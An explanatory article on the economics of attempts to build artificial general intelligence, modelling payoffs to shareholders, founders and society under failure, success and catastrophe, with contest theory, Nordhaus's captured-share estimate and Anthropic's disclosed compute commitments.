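# Economic payoffs to firms and investors from attempts to build artificial general intelligence

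## The three outcomes of an AGI attempt and how a payoff is calculated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are trying to build it, largely with investors' money. An attempt can fail, succeed commercially or end in catastrophe, and the developer, its investors and the public receive very different payoffs in each case. Economists have begun to model these payoffs, using the tools they apply to patent races and risky investments, to work out when a self-interested firm would attempt to build AGI.

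An attempt is a firm's whole programme of spending aimed at AGI. It includes chips, data centres, salaries and abandoned experiments, as well as the system that might achieve AGI.

### What counts as AGI

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work it can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work that people now do. Each task can then be replicated with a finite amount of computing. This makes automation feasible but not necessarily worthwhile, because the computing for a task may cost more than paying a person to do it. AGI in Restrepo's sense could therefore exist while many people kept their jobs. Restrepo also distinguishes AGI from "transformative AI", which is AI that significantly changes the economy, and from superintelligence, which is AGI that has improved itself until it far exceeds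 human ability.

Other definitions are looser. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", a definition that Hanna and Bender (2025) quote critically in *The Myth of AGI*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists definitions based on results rather than abilities, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. A definition can also have legal consequences. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI and set out a process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. In April 2026 the companies made OpenAI's revenue-share payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the industry, took as the end of the AGI clause.

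People disagree about whether anyone has already built AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the date much earlier. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, because they were general even when they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Hanna and Bender think the argument is empty, since in their view the term has no precise meaning and its definitions mostly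 suit the people using it to raise money.

The formal models avoid these difficulties by treating AGI as a threshold and assuming that a firm is paid when it crosses. Even *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which lets capability rise smoothly from 0 to 1, pays the laboratories only when they reach 1. But if Brockman is right, the technical threshold has already been crossed and most of the money has yet to be earned, so it helps to distinguish when a system works from when it makes money.

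### Failure, success and catastrophe

Failure means the spending doesn't earn an adequate return. Success means the firm builds AGI that works and that it can sell. Catastrophe means the AGI causes a disaster on a very large scale.

The simplest way to fail is never to reach AGI. Naudé and Gries model the attempt as an investment subject to sudden breakthroughs and setbacks. The size and frequency of these jumps determine the best amount of time and money to spend, which Naudé and Gries find may be more than most private entrepreneurs can afford.

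A firm can also build a working system and still fail as a business, for example by arriving second. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses S for the follower's share, the part of the prize that goes to the second firm. Suppose the prize is 50, S is 10% and each firm has already spent 10. The follower collects 5, for a net loss of 5. Tan expects S to be close to zero, because the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about rivalry between states, questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

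A firm could also build AGI on time and make no money from it. *AGI companies won't profit from AGI* describes how this could happen. Once AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, firms with similar chips and data end up with nearly the same software. Customers then have little reason to prefer one seller, so the sellers cut prices until they have no margin left. Society would become far richer without the firms' shareholders doing so. The essay allows for exceptions, such as a firm whose lead is long enough to give it a monopoly, or one with data that nobody else has. How much of the value a developer would keep is a large, separate question, so the payoff calculation treats that share as a number that might be very small.

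"Catastrophe" also covers a wide range of outcomes. Gan uses it to mean a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Tan separates disasters that a society survives, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, from those that it does not. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. Anthropic also warns there that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm.

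### The parts of the calculation

An expected payoff is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected payoff of 5.

A sunk cost is money that a firm has spent and cannot recover. A firm counts a project's full cost when deciding whether to start, but later ignores whatever it has already spent when deciding whether to continue. Suppose a project costs 10 in total, and after the firm has spent 6, the outlook worsens so that finishing would bring in only 5 on average. The firm would not have started if it had known this, because 5 is less than 10. But it now does better to finish, because the remaining cost of 4 is less than the 5 it expects to receive.

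A private payoff is what the decision-maker gains or loses, and a social payoff is the total for literally everyone affected. If a factory earns 5 and does 8 in damage to the river that a town drinks from, its private payoff is +5 and the social payoff is −3. Tan finds the best decision for two players by adding up their payoffs, which counts the catastrophe loss once for each player. Gan adds up the payoffs of all the competing laboratories but notes that the total is not the social payoff, because it omits what customers gain and what outsiders lose.

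In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Imagine two firms that can each work carefully or fast. If both are careful, each earns 10; if both are fast, each earns 4; if only one is fast, it earns 15 and the careful one earns nothing. Each firm earns more by working fast whatever its rival does, so both work fast and earn 4. This is an equilibrium because a firm that slowed down alone would earn nothing, even though both firms would prefer that both be careful. Races between AGI developers can have the same payoff structure.

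For a single attempt, the pieces fit together like this:

Expected payoff = (chance of success × k × W) − (chance of catastrophe × the loss that falls on the decision-maker) − I

W is the total value of successful AGI to everyone. The captured share, k, is the fraction of W that the developer keeps as profit, so the developer's prize is V = kW. For society as a whole, k is 1, because whatever the developer does not keep goes to someone else. I is the money that the firm must spend and cannot recover.

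Failure has no term in the sum because it earns nothing, and the firm pays I whatever the outcome. All amounts are present values, so a prize ten years away must be discounted before it is added.

### One attempt, three answers

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. An attempt has a 50% chance of failure, a 40% chance of success and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Failure means the attempt never produces AGI, so society gains nothing from it either. Total value W is 1,000 and the captured share k is 5%, so the prize is 50. The cost I is 10.

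| Whose payoff (illustrative) | Value of success | Further loss in a catastrophe | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 50 | 0 | 0.4 × 50 − 10 | +10 |
| Founder | 50 | 100 | 0.4 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 − 10 | 0 |
| Society | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 − 10 | −610 |

For simplicity, the shareholder and the founder each represent the whole private side of the venture, so each invests the full 10 and would collect the full 50 from a success. Limited liability means the shareholder can lose only the amount invested. The founder has the same financial stake, plus a personal loss of 100 in a catastrophe, which would also destroy the founder's life, family and future. Society collects twenty times as much as either of them from a success and loses 10,000 in a catastrophe. The same attempt can therefore be good, neutral or bad, depending on whose payoff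 is counted.

The first two rows differ because modellers must choose whether a disaster leaves a firm with nothing or with a loss. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016 as giving every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster. In Gan's model, a catastrophe likewise wipes out each laboratory's stake but adds no further loss. Tan subtracts a further loss, D. When the payoff is zero, a disaster only takes away the prize a firm hoped for, but when D is large enough, a firm deciding alone would rather have no AGI than gamble on it.

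Tan's formula for the payoff to the firm that deploys first is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, where π, the safety probability, is the chance that AGI causes no catastrophe once deployed. The formula assumes the firm already has a system to deploy, so unlike the example, it leaves out the chance that an attempt never produces one. In the example, 50% of all attempts produce a deployable system and 40% of all attempts produce one that causes no catastrophe, so π is 40/50, or 80%.

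If the chance of catastrophe doubles to 20% and the chance of failure falls to 40%, with success still at 40%, the shareholder's payoff stays at +10, because the shareholder loses the same stake in either a failure or a catastrophe. The founder's payoff drops to −10 and society's to −1,610. A shareholder who cares only about money would therefore pay nothing to prevent the added risk of catastrophe, unless it also reduced the chance of success.

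### Guessed probabilities and the price of extinction

There is no record of past attempts from which to estimate the probabilities in such a sum. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. One of the company's researchers has put the odds of extinction at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. These are personal judgements about AI as a whole, whereas the formula needs the risk that a single attempt adds. Gan runs the same model with catastrophe probabilities of 75% and 25%, and writes that the numbers "describe a scenario". Tan treats both π and D as unobservable. In the running example, raising the catastrophe probability to 25% and reducing the chance of failure to match would move society's payoff from −610 to −2,110.

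An average payoff can also be a poor basis for a decision. Tan assumes that players are risk-neutral, so they value a 40% chance of 50 as much as a certain 20. An investor with a hundred different holdings can be nearly risk-neutral, but that attitude is harder to defend for a loss that can happen only once and would affect everyone.

The loss from extinction is harder to estimate than the probabilities, because people dispute whether extinction has a price at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard identity that an expected loss is the probability of an event times the average loss if the event happens, and adds that the identity assigns no agreed value to humanity's future. Anyone calculating the expected loss therefore has to choose that value.

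Lawyers and physicists faced the problem before AI researchers did, because of fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) multiplies a standard figure of $5 million per life by the number of people alive, which gives $30 quadrillion for six billion people. The article rejects the method of the judge and scholar Richard Posner, who had set a lower value on a life when the probability of losing it was very small. It also tries valuing each year of life at $129,000 over the Earth's remaining lifetime, which comes to about $774 trillion per year.

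The result then depends on whether people who do not yet exist count. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* roughly estimates that ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, would add up to 10<sup>17</sup> lives over the Earth's remaining billion years, ten million times the number alive at once. The paper calls counting these future lives controversial and asks, "a cost to whom?"

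Economists can avoid pricing lives one by one by asking how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up to eliminate the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that the planner would give up a substantial share even when the long-run risk is almost negligible, especially if the planner is patient and AI promises fast growth. This method still requires a value judgement about how patient the planner should be.

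The 10,000 in the example is therefore a placeholder. Society breaks even if the loss is 3,900, a little under four times the total value of success, so anyone who thinks the end of civilisation is worse than that will calculate a negative payoff for society. Multiplying the 10,000 by ten million to account for future generations lowers society's payoff to about minus ten billion, and the cost of the attempt and even the value of success then barely affect the result. The shareholder's payoff stays at +10 regardless of the size of this loss.

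## Failure: what is lost when the spending does not pay off

In the running example, failure is a single event that has a 50% chance and costs the firm 10. Real attempts can fail in several ways. The technology may stall before it reaches AGI, a rival may get there first, or customers may buy less than the firm can supply. The loss depends on which happens, because each leaves the firm with different assets.

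### What survives a failed attempt

An attempt to build artificial general intelligence leaves behind chips, data centres, experienced staff and the firm's existing AI products. If the technology stalls, those products still work and customers may keep paying for them, but the firm will have far more computing power than the products need. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. A stall could leave the first amount, about four-fifths of the total, without a purpose.

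If a rival builds AGI first, a firm's products may lose most of their customers. The firm's chips could still hold their value, because the rival would need a great deal of computing power to run AGI. Other employers would also want the firm's engineers. If demand falls short instead, the products are as good as before, but there are more chips than paying work for them. Other developers would probably be selling spare chips at the same time, which would lower the resale price.

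The example's cost of 10 counts only money that the firm cannot recover. Suppose the firm actually spends 14, of which 8 goes on chips and buildings. With some illustrative resale values, the loss could vary like this:

| Cause of failure (illustrative) | Spent | Recovered by selling chips and buildings | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stalls | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Rival wins | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Demand falls short | 14 | 1 | 13 |

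A developer that rents its computing power has no chips to sell. The chips remain an asset for their owner, and the developer may owe rent on them for years.

### The option to stop

A firm that pays for an attempt in stages can stop when the outlook worsens. Suppose the firm in the example spends 4, learns whether the attempt will fail, and then decides whether to spend the other 6. Half the time it stops and saves 6. Its expected cost falls from 10 to 7, and the shareholder's expected payoff rises from +10 to +13. The option to stop is therefore worth 3. A firm gives up that option if it signs a binding contract for the full 10 at the start.

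Suppliers usually charge less for a long commitment, so the firm has to weigh the discount against the option to cancel. With a 50% chance of stopping, it would pay up to twice as much for computing power that it could cancel, because it would need that power only half the time. With a 10% chance, it would pay only about 11% more. Long contracts therefore suit firms that are confident they will want to continue.

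Anthropic buys computing power under both short-term and multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's statement that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable multi-year capacity. Anthropic pays part of the difference for flexibility, and probably part because it needs more chips quickly.

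Some of the long contracts have "take-or-pay" terms, which require the buyer to pay for a minimum amount even if it doesn't use it. Others are easier to leave. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At the full monthly rate, Anthropic was therefore committed to about $4 billion at any time. SpaceX could also end the deal while Anthropic still needed the capacity.

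Take-or-pay terms also affect whether a firm should continue a project, because the firm owes future payments even if it stops. If those payments cover all the remaining cost and the firm can't resell the capacity, finishing costs nothing extra, so it should continue for any positive return. A heavily committed developer may therefore keep going long after a more flexible one would have given up.

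### Contests in which the losers also pay

So far the firm has had no rivals. Economists call a competition a "contest" when everyone pays for their own efforts and only the winner collects the prize. Lawsuits and lobbying are common examples.

In the standard lottery contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if each unit of money bought one lottery ticket. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) gives the solution for N identical firms that care only about expected profit. If the expected prize is R, each firm spends R(N − 1)/N² and expects a profit of R/N².

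In the running example, the prize is 50 and the chance of success is 40%, so the expected prize is 20. Suppose two rival firms compete for it and each spends 5. Each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 10, so each expects a profit of 5. If one firm spent 6 instead, its expected profit would fall to 4.91, and if it spent 4, to 4.89. Neither firm gains by changing only its own spending, so this is an equilibrium. Both would be better off if each spent only 1, with an expected profit of 9 each, but either could then raise its own expected profit to about 12 by spending 3.5.

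| Number of firms (illustrative) | Each spends | All spend | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.2 |

As the field grows, each firm spends less but the total rises. With five firms, at least four lose the whole 3.2 each put in, and 60% of the time all five do, because nobody succeeds. A fixed cost of entry uses up still more. If every firm had to pay 1 to enter, only four would do so. They would spend 19 between them, leaving a total expected profit of 1.

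People in experiments spend even more than the theory predicts. Sheremeta describes a 1989 study by Millner and Pratt in which pairs of participants competed for $8. The theory predicted that each would spend $2, but the average was $2.24. Across a sample of 30 contest experiments, the median overspend was 72%. If the five firms overspent by that much, each would pay about 5.5 for a chance worth 4. One explanation is that people enjoy winning. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, more than 40% of participants paid to compete for a prize of zero. A wish to be first could plausibly affect company boards too, although they have advisers and much more time than laboratory participants.

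Spending can use up the entire expected prize if the biggest spender is certain to win. This kind of contest is called an all-pay auction and is widely used to model research races (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996, *The all-pay auction with complete information*). No fixed level of spending is stable. If two firms competing for a prize worth 20 each spent 5, either could spend 5.01 and be sure of winning. They could keep outbidding each other up to 20, at which point either would do better to drop out.

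In equilibrium, each of the two firms therefore picks an amount at random between 0 and 20, so that its rival cannot narrowly outbid it. A firm that spends 8 wins 40% of the time, so its expected winnings are also 8, and it makes no profit on average. The same holds for any other amount in the range. Each firm spends 10 on average, so together they spend an average of 20, though the total can reach nearly 40.

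Competition can waste the full value of the prize even if the biggest spender sometimes loses. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula for cases between the lottery and the auction, using a number for how strongly spending affects the odds. The number is 1 for the lottery, where spending twice as much as a rival makes a firm twice as likely to win. At 1.5, two firms competing for a prize of 20 would each expect a net gain of 2.5. At 2, where spending twice as much makes a firm four times as likely to win, they would expect no net gain. AGI research probably lies somewhere in this range, since more chips improve a firm's odds but a rival with fewer chips can still win with an unexpected idea.

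### Naudé and Dimitri's model of the AGI race

Naudé and Dimitri (2020) model the AGI race as a contest that everyone can lose, because the technology may be too difficult. With two teams, a team's chance of winning is

a × x / (b + x + y)

where x is the team's own spending and y is its rival's. The number a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures the difficulty of the research. Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team wants the best possible chance of winning, and will spend up to the point where its expected profit is zero.

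The result depends on a "competition coefficient" that combines a team's technology, costs and difficulties. For a prize of 50, the coefficient is 50a − b, where b is the difficulty. If two teams both face a difficulty of 5, a leader with an a of 40% has a coefficient of 15, and a rival with an a of 30% has a coefficient of 10. The leader spends 15 for a 30% chance of winning, which is worth 15, so it breaks even on average. The rival would lose money on any amount it spent, so it stays out.

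A leader that cares about profit would spend only 5 if it faced no rival, which leaves room for the weaker team to enter. In the new equilibrium, the leader spends 3.75 and the weaker team spends 6.25. The leader now expects a profit of 1.25, but the chance that either team succeeds falls from 30% to 22.5%. A leader that spends less can therefore attract competition even as total spending falls.

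Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will try to build AGI, so there are unlikely ever to be very many. They estimate that about half a dozen could seriously compete. They also find that a second prize, for an advanced system that falls short of AGI, makes teams invest more and makes AGI more likely. They recommend taxes and government purchasing to reduce the danger of an unsafe AGI.

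The prediction that few teams would compete has held up well. But the model allows more than one team to compete for the single prize only if their coefficients are exactly equal or their goals differ, which is hard to reconcile with several unequal companies spending heavily at once. Naudé and Dimitri cited data showing that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that list, so having few competitors does not mean that the same firms will keep the lead.

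### Changing the assumptions

In the lottery contest and the all-pay auction, the prize is fixed, so extra spending only affects who wins it. In AI, extra spending may also make success more likely or bring it sooner, in which case some of that spending benefits society. But the prize can shrink, for instance if several firms succeed and compete on price.

Costs may not be proportional either. A firm that wants twice as much computing power this year may have to pay more than twice as much. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of the prize that firms spend when costs rise this way. If doubling the effort quadruples the cost, then by its formula five firms spend 40% of the prize instead of 80%, because the rising cost of extra effort makes them stop sooner.

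The simple models assume that each firm chooses its spending once, but AI companies can adjust theirs after seeing how their rivals' latest systems perform. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that in contests fought over a series of battles, expected spending stays below the value of the prize. A firm that falls behind becomes discouraged and cuts back. The limit on spending moves closer to the full value of the prize as the number of battles needed to win grows, so a long race could still consume most of that value.

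Firms waste less when they value winning differently than when they value it equally. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* explains that in an all-pay auction with one prize, only a firm that values winning more than any rival does can expect a profit. Suppose winning is worth 20 to one firm and 12 to the other. The weaker firm will never spend more than 12, so the stronger one can secure a profit of about 8 by spending just over 12. In equilibrium their combined spending averages 9.6, less than half of what two firms that both valued winning at 20 would spend, but an investor in the weaker firm still expects to earn nothing.

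Another assumption in the models is that losers get nothing for their money, but AI developers already sell what they build along the way. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues that the company has used up very little of its investors' money, noting that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

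The reply is good for past spending but weaker for future spending, because revenue encourages firms to spend more. Suppose that ordinary products earn back half of every unit spent. Each firm in the two-firm lottery contest then spends 10 instead of 5, and its expected profit is still 5. If the product revenue fails to appear, each firm will have spent 10 for a chance worth 10, and its expected profit falls to zero. Naudé and Dimitri's second prize has a similar effect on spending.

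Product revenue may also depend on continuing to train new models. A developer that stopped could save most of its computing costs, but its customers might soon leave for a better model. To that extent, research spending is a cost of keeping the existing business as well as a bet on AGI.

### How much one developer has committed

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026 and later amended, shows how large these bets have become. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue reached $17.0 billion that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the previous quarter. Major causes were expensive short-term computing and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The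 net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge for the increased value of the company's convertible notes.

Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its losses. Kahn's report on the first filing put total commitments at up to $750 billion, and Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion. By November 10 the disclosed total was $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year.

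Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. When its commitments totaled $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion of that came from agreements that the company could terminate or that depended on conditions not yet met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The remaining $680 billion or so is harder to avoid. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed dollar amount.

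Its customers have made far smaller commitments. Most pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reported that in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue yet to come in, around 1% of what it has since committed to spend. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would shift some of the risk to those customers.

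Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice the commitments due in the following twelve months, which gives it a cushion for a bad year. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to competitors if it had too little capacity and could be unable to pay its bills if it had too much. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expected to do better about nine times out of ten. The plan depends on that forecast, and a company whose revenue has grown twelvefold in a year has little history on which to base one.

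### Suppliers and lenders

If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers would bear much of the loss. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. Anthropic pays only as they deliver that capacity, so they must build or buy much of it before they are paid. After a default, they would keep the chips and could use them for their own products or rent them to someone else. They could do so more easily if Anthropic had lost to a rival than if the whole industry had run short of customers.

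All three companies have also invested in Anthropic and buy its products. A failure could therefore cost them an investment as well as a customer. Some suppliers may also lend to it. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Anthropic is also arranging its own data centres, for which partners secure the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The rent is $125.2 billion over five years.

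Outside lenders can take on the risk without lending to Anthropic directly. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026, though there was no public confirmation that it had closed. A special-purpose company would borrow money, buy Google's specialised AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the lenders would depend on what the chips could still earn or sell for. Broadcom, a supplier, would support that value for the lenders with the first claim on repayment. It would therefore bear some of the loss, and its own sales would suffer in an industry-wide slump.

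## How much of the value of success the developer keeps

Customers pay a seller only for what its product offers beyond the next-best alternative, so a developer could build AGI that is worth a great deal to the world and still earn very little from it.

Suppose an AGI does a job worth $110 to a customer, using computing power that costs $10, so the job creates $100 of value. A developer with no rivals could charge almost $110 and keep nearly all of that value. Suppose instead that a rival has a slightly worse system, whose work would be worth $105, and is willing to sell at its cost of $10. The customer would gain $95 from that deal, so the leader can charge no more than $15 and keeps at most $5. If the two systems are equally good, the sellers undercut each other until the price reaches $10, and neither keeps any of the value.

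The customer gets the same work in each case, but the share of its value the developer captures, k, is nearly 100% with no rival, 5% with a slightly worse rival and zero with an equal one. The 5% in the running example therefore fits a developer that is a little ahead. "Cost" here means the cost of running the system, so a developer that sells at cost never recovers the money it has already spent on research.

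Forecasts of AGI profits can confuse the total value, W, with the developer's prize, V. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) notes that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, claims a potential market of $28.5 trillion in its share prospectus, about 80% of it for "enterprise applications". The world market for IT and software is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion. Graylin, a technology executive and investor, concludes that SpaceX must be counting the wages of office workers whom AI might replace, which total roughly $30 trillion a year worldwide. Those wages roughly indicate what AGI could be worth to employers, but competition would determine how much of that value the developer kept.

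### Nordhaus's estimate

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. The estimate covers American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

Nordhaus asked whether better technology mainly lowers prices for buyers or raises profits for sellers. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, his estimate that innovators keep 2.2% of the value comes from two others. Innovators capture about 7% of the value in the first year, and their extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire, imitators catch up and better products appear.

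Suppose an innovation saves society 100 a year forever, and the innovator keeps 7 of that in the first year, 5.6 in the second and less than 1 by the tenth. If future years are discounted at an illustrative 9%, the innovator's profits are worth about 24 today and society's gains about 1,110, so the innovator keeps about 2.2% of the value.

In the running example, the shareholder breaks even if the developer keeps 2.5% of the value of success, so at Nordhaus's average share, the shareholder's gain of 10 would become a loss of 1.2.

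| Captured share (illustrative) | Prize | Shareholder's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | −6 |
| 2.2% | 22 | −1.2 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | +10 |
| 10% | 100 | +30 |
| 50% | 500 | +190 |

The founder, who also fears a catastrophe, needs a share of 5% to break even. Society's payoff is −610 in every row, although a monopolist's high prices could lower it by deterring some customers.

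Using Nordhaus's figure in the example gives a rough comparison, because he counted only profit above the normal return on investment, whereas the developer's prize must also cover the 10 the developer spent. A developer that did as well as the average innovator might therefore do better than −1.2.

Industries also differ widely from the average. Drug companies have strong patents and may keep a large part of the value they create, while improvements in weather forecasting are public knowledge and mostly benefit users. AGI could fall anywhere in between. Its methods may leak or be easy to rediscover, but running it takes expensive equipment that an imitator would also need.

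Nordhaus suggests that part of the internet bubble of the late 1990s may have come from investors overestimating the share of value that technology companies could keep. He calculated how much the boom should have added to the companies' value. If they could keep 90% of the value they created, the increase should have been $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. With the same productivity gains but the shares he estimated for the economy as a whole, it should have been only $400 billion.

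A small share can still be worth a lot if the total is large enough. If W were 10,000 instead of 1,000, a share of 2.2% would give the shareholder an expected payoff of +78. In dollars, 2.2% of $30 trillion is $660 billion a year, nearly ten times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Successful AGI would be a bad investment only if the developer's share were tiny or the total value were lower than expected.

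### Similar hardware and data

One argument is that self-improving AI will leave developers selling identical products at cost. Developers would then keep almost none of the value of success, and the profit would go to whoever owns the inputs that remain scarce. The argument's first premise is that developers use similar hardware and data.

The leading developers buy chips from the same few suppliers and train their models on much of the same public text, but they have different amounts of computing power. A firm with twice as many chips could run twice as many automated researchers and serve customers whom its rivals had to turn away. Google also designs its own chips, which could give it a cost advantage over developers that rent hardware.

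The usual reply is that a firm with an advantage in chips earns its profit from the chips, whatever software runs on them. Google could collect that profit by renting its chips to other developers, as it already does to Anthropic. The reply is reasonable, but the source of the profit matters little to Google's shareholders, who receive the money either way, and much more to investors in a developer that owns no chips.

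Data raises a similar issue. Coding assistants and chatbots constantly collect corrections from their users, so the firm with the most users can learn things that its rivals can't. It could use the data itself or sell it, much as financial data companies profit by supplying hedge funds that compete fiercely with each other. Either way, the firm earns a return on its data, but that return might not last, since an AGI that learned as efficiently as a person would need far fewer examples.

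### Similar software

Once AI systems do most of the research, each firm's system will look for better training methods and faster code. Firms with similar resources should find solutions that work about equally well, even if the designs differ. Customers care about performance, so a different design that does the same work at the same cost gives its owner no pricing power.

This convergence would take time, and a short lead could be very valuable. Suppose the example's total value of 1,000 comes from benefits of 50 a year forever, discounted at 5%. A developer that had AGI to itself for six months and captured all the benefits in that time would collect about 25, which is the break-even prize. If it captured half the benefits, it would need a year. In practice it would probably need longer, because customers take time to adopt new technology and the early benefits would be smaller.

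Graylin doubts that any lead would last, and points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. But by the same arithmetic, even a four-year monopoly on AGI would still be worth up to 18% of the total.

A lead could also grow. The argument that competitors will catch up depends on self-improvement slowing down as systems approach some limit. If systems instead improve faster as they get better, the leader pulls further ahead. It might then use its advantage to buy up chips, undercut every competitor or gain political and military power, and so turn a lead of a few months into a lasting monopoly.

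The possibility of a monopoly can affect investors' decisions even if they think it unlikely. Suppose a successful developer has a 5% chance of a monopoly that keeps half of the total value, and otherwise keeps nothing. Its average share is 2.5%, which is enough for the shareholder to break even, although 95% of successes earn no profit. But the profits of such a monopoly would be an obvious target for taxation or seizure, and a company powerful enough to resist a government would be a danger to everyone else.

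Anthropic's plans depend heavily on using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that this process, "closing the loop", is the core of the business, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. This is compatible with the argument that developers will earn little. Each firm may have to automate its research to stay in business, yet gain no advantage because its rivals have done the same.

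### Selling at cost

Even identical products can sell for different prices if switching suppliers is expensive. A company that has built an AI system into its daily work may have to rewrite software, retrain staff and repeat its security checks before it can switch. If that costs 3, the existing supplier can charge up to 3 more than a rival. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, says Anthropic needs to create these costs by becoming embedded in its customers' work. But AGI could undermine this strategy, because a rival's AGI could do much of the switching work.

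A shortage of computing power can also hold prices up, because a seller has little reason to undercut a rival if it has no spare capacity to serve the rival's customers. But the shortage makes chips more expensive too, so the developer keeps the gain only if it had already secured its computing power at a lower price. A long contract can therefore be valuable during a shortage, but it becomes a burden if the shortage ends.

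Instead of selling its AGI, a developer might prefer to use it to design drugs or trade shares and keep the proceeds. Most of the advantage would disappear once rivals had equally good systems, because they could enter the same businesses. Patents are an exception, because they usually last 20 years. A developer with a six-month lead could file many drug patents in that time and earn money from them long after every competitor had AGI.

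Fixed costs are also a problem for the argument. If every developer expects to sell at running cost, none can expect to recover the cost of the next model. Some will stop building new models or leave the market, and those that remain can charge more. In the long run, there could be a few firms that cover their costs. This may happen slowly, because a firm that already has a working model will keep selling it at any price above its running cost.

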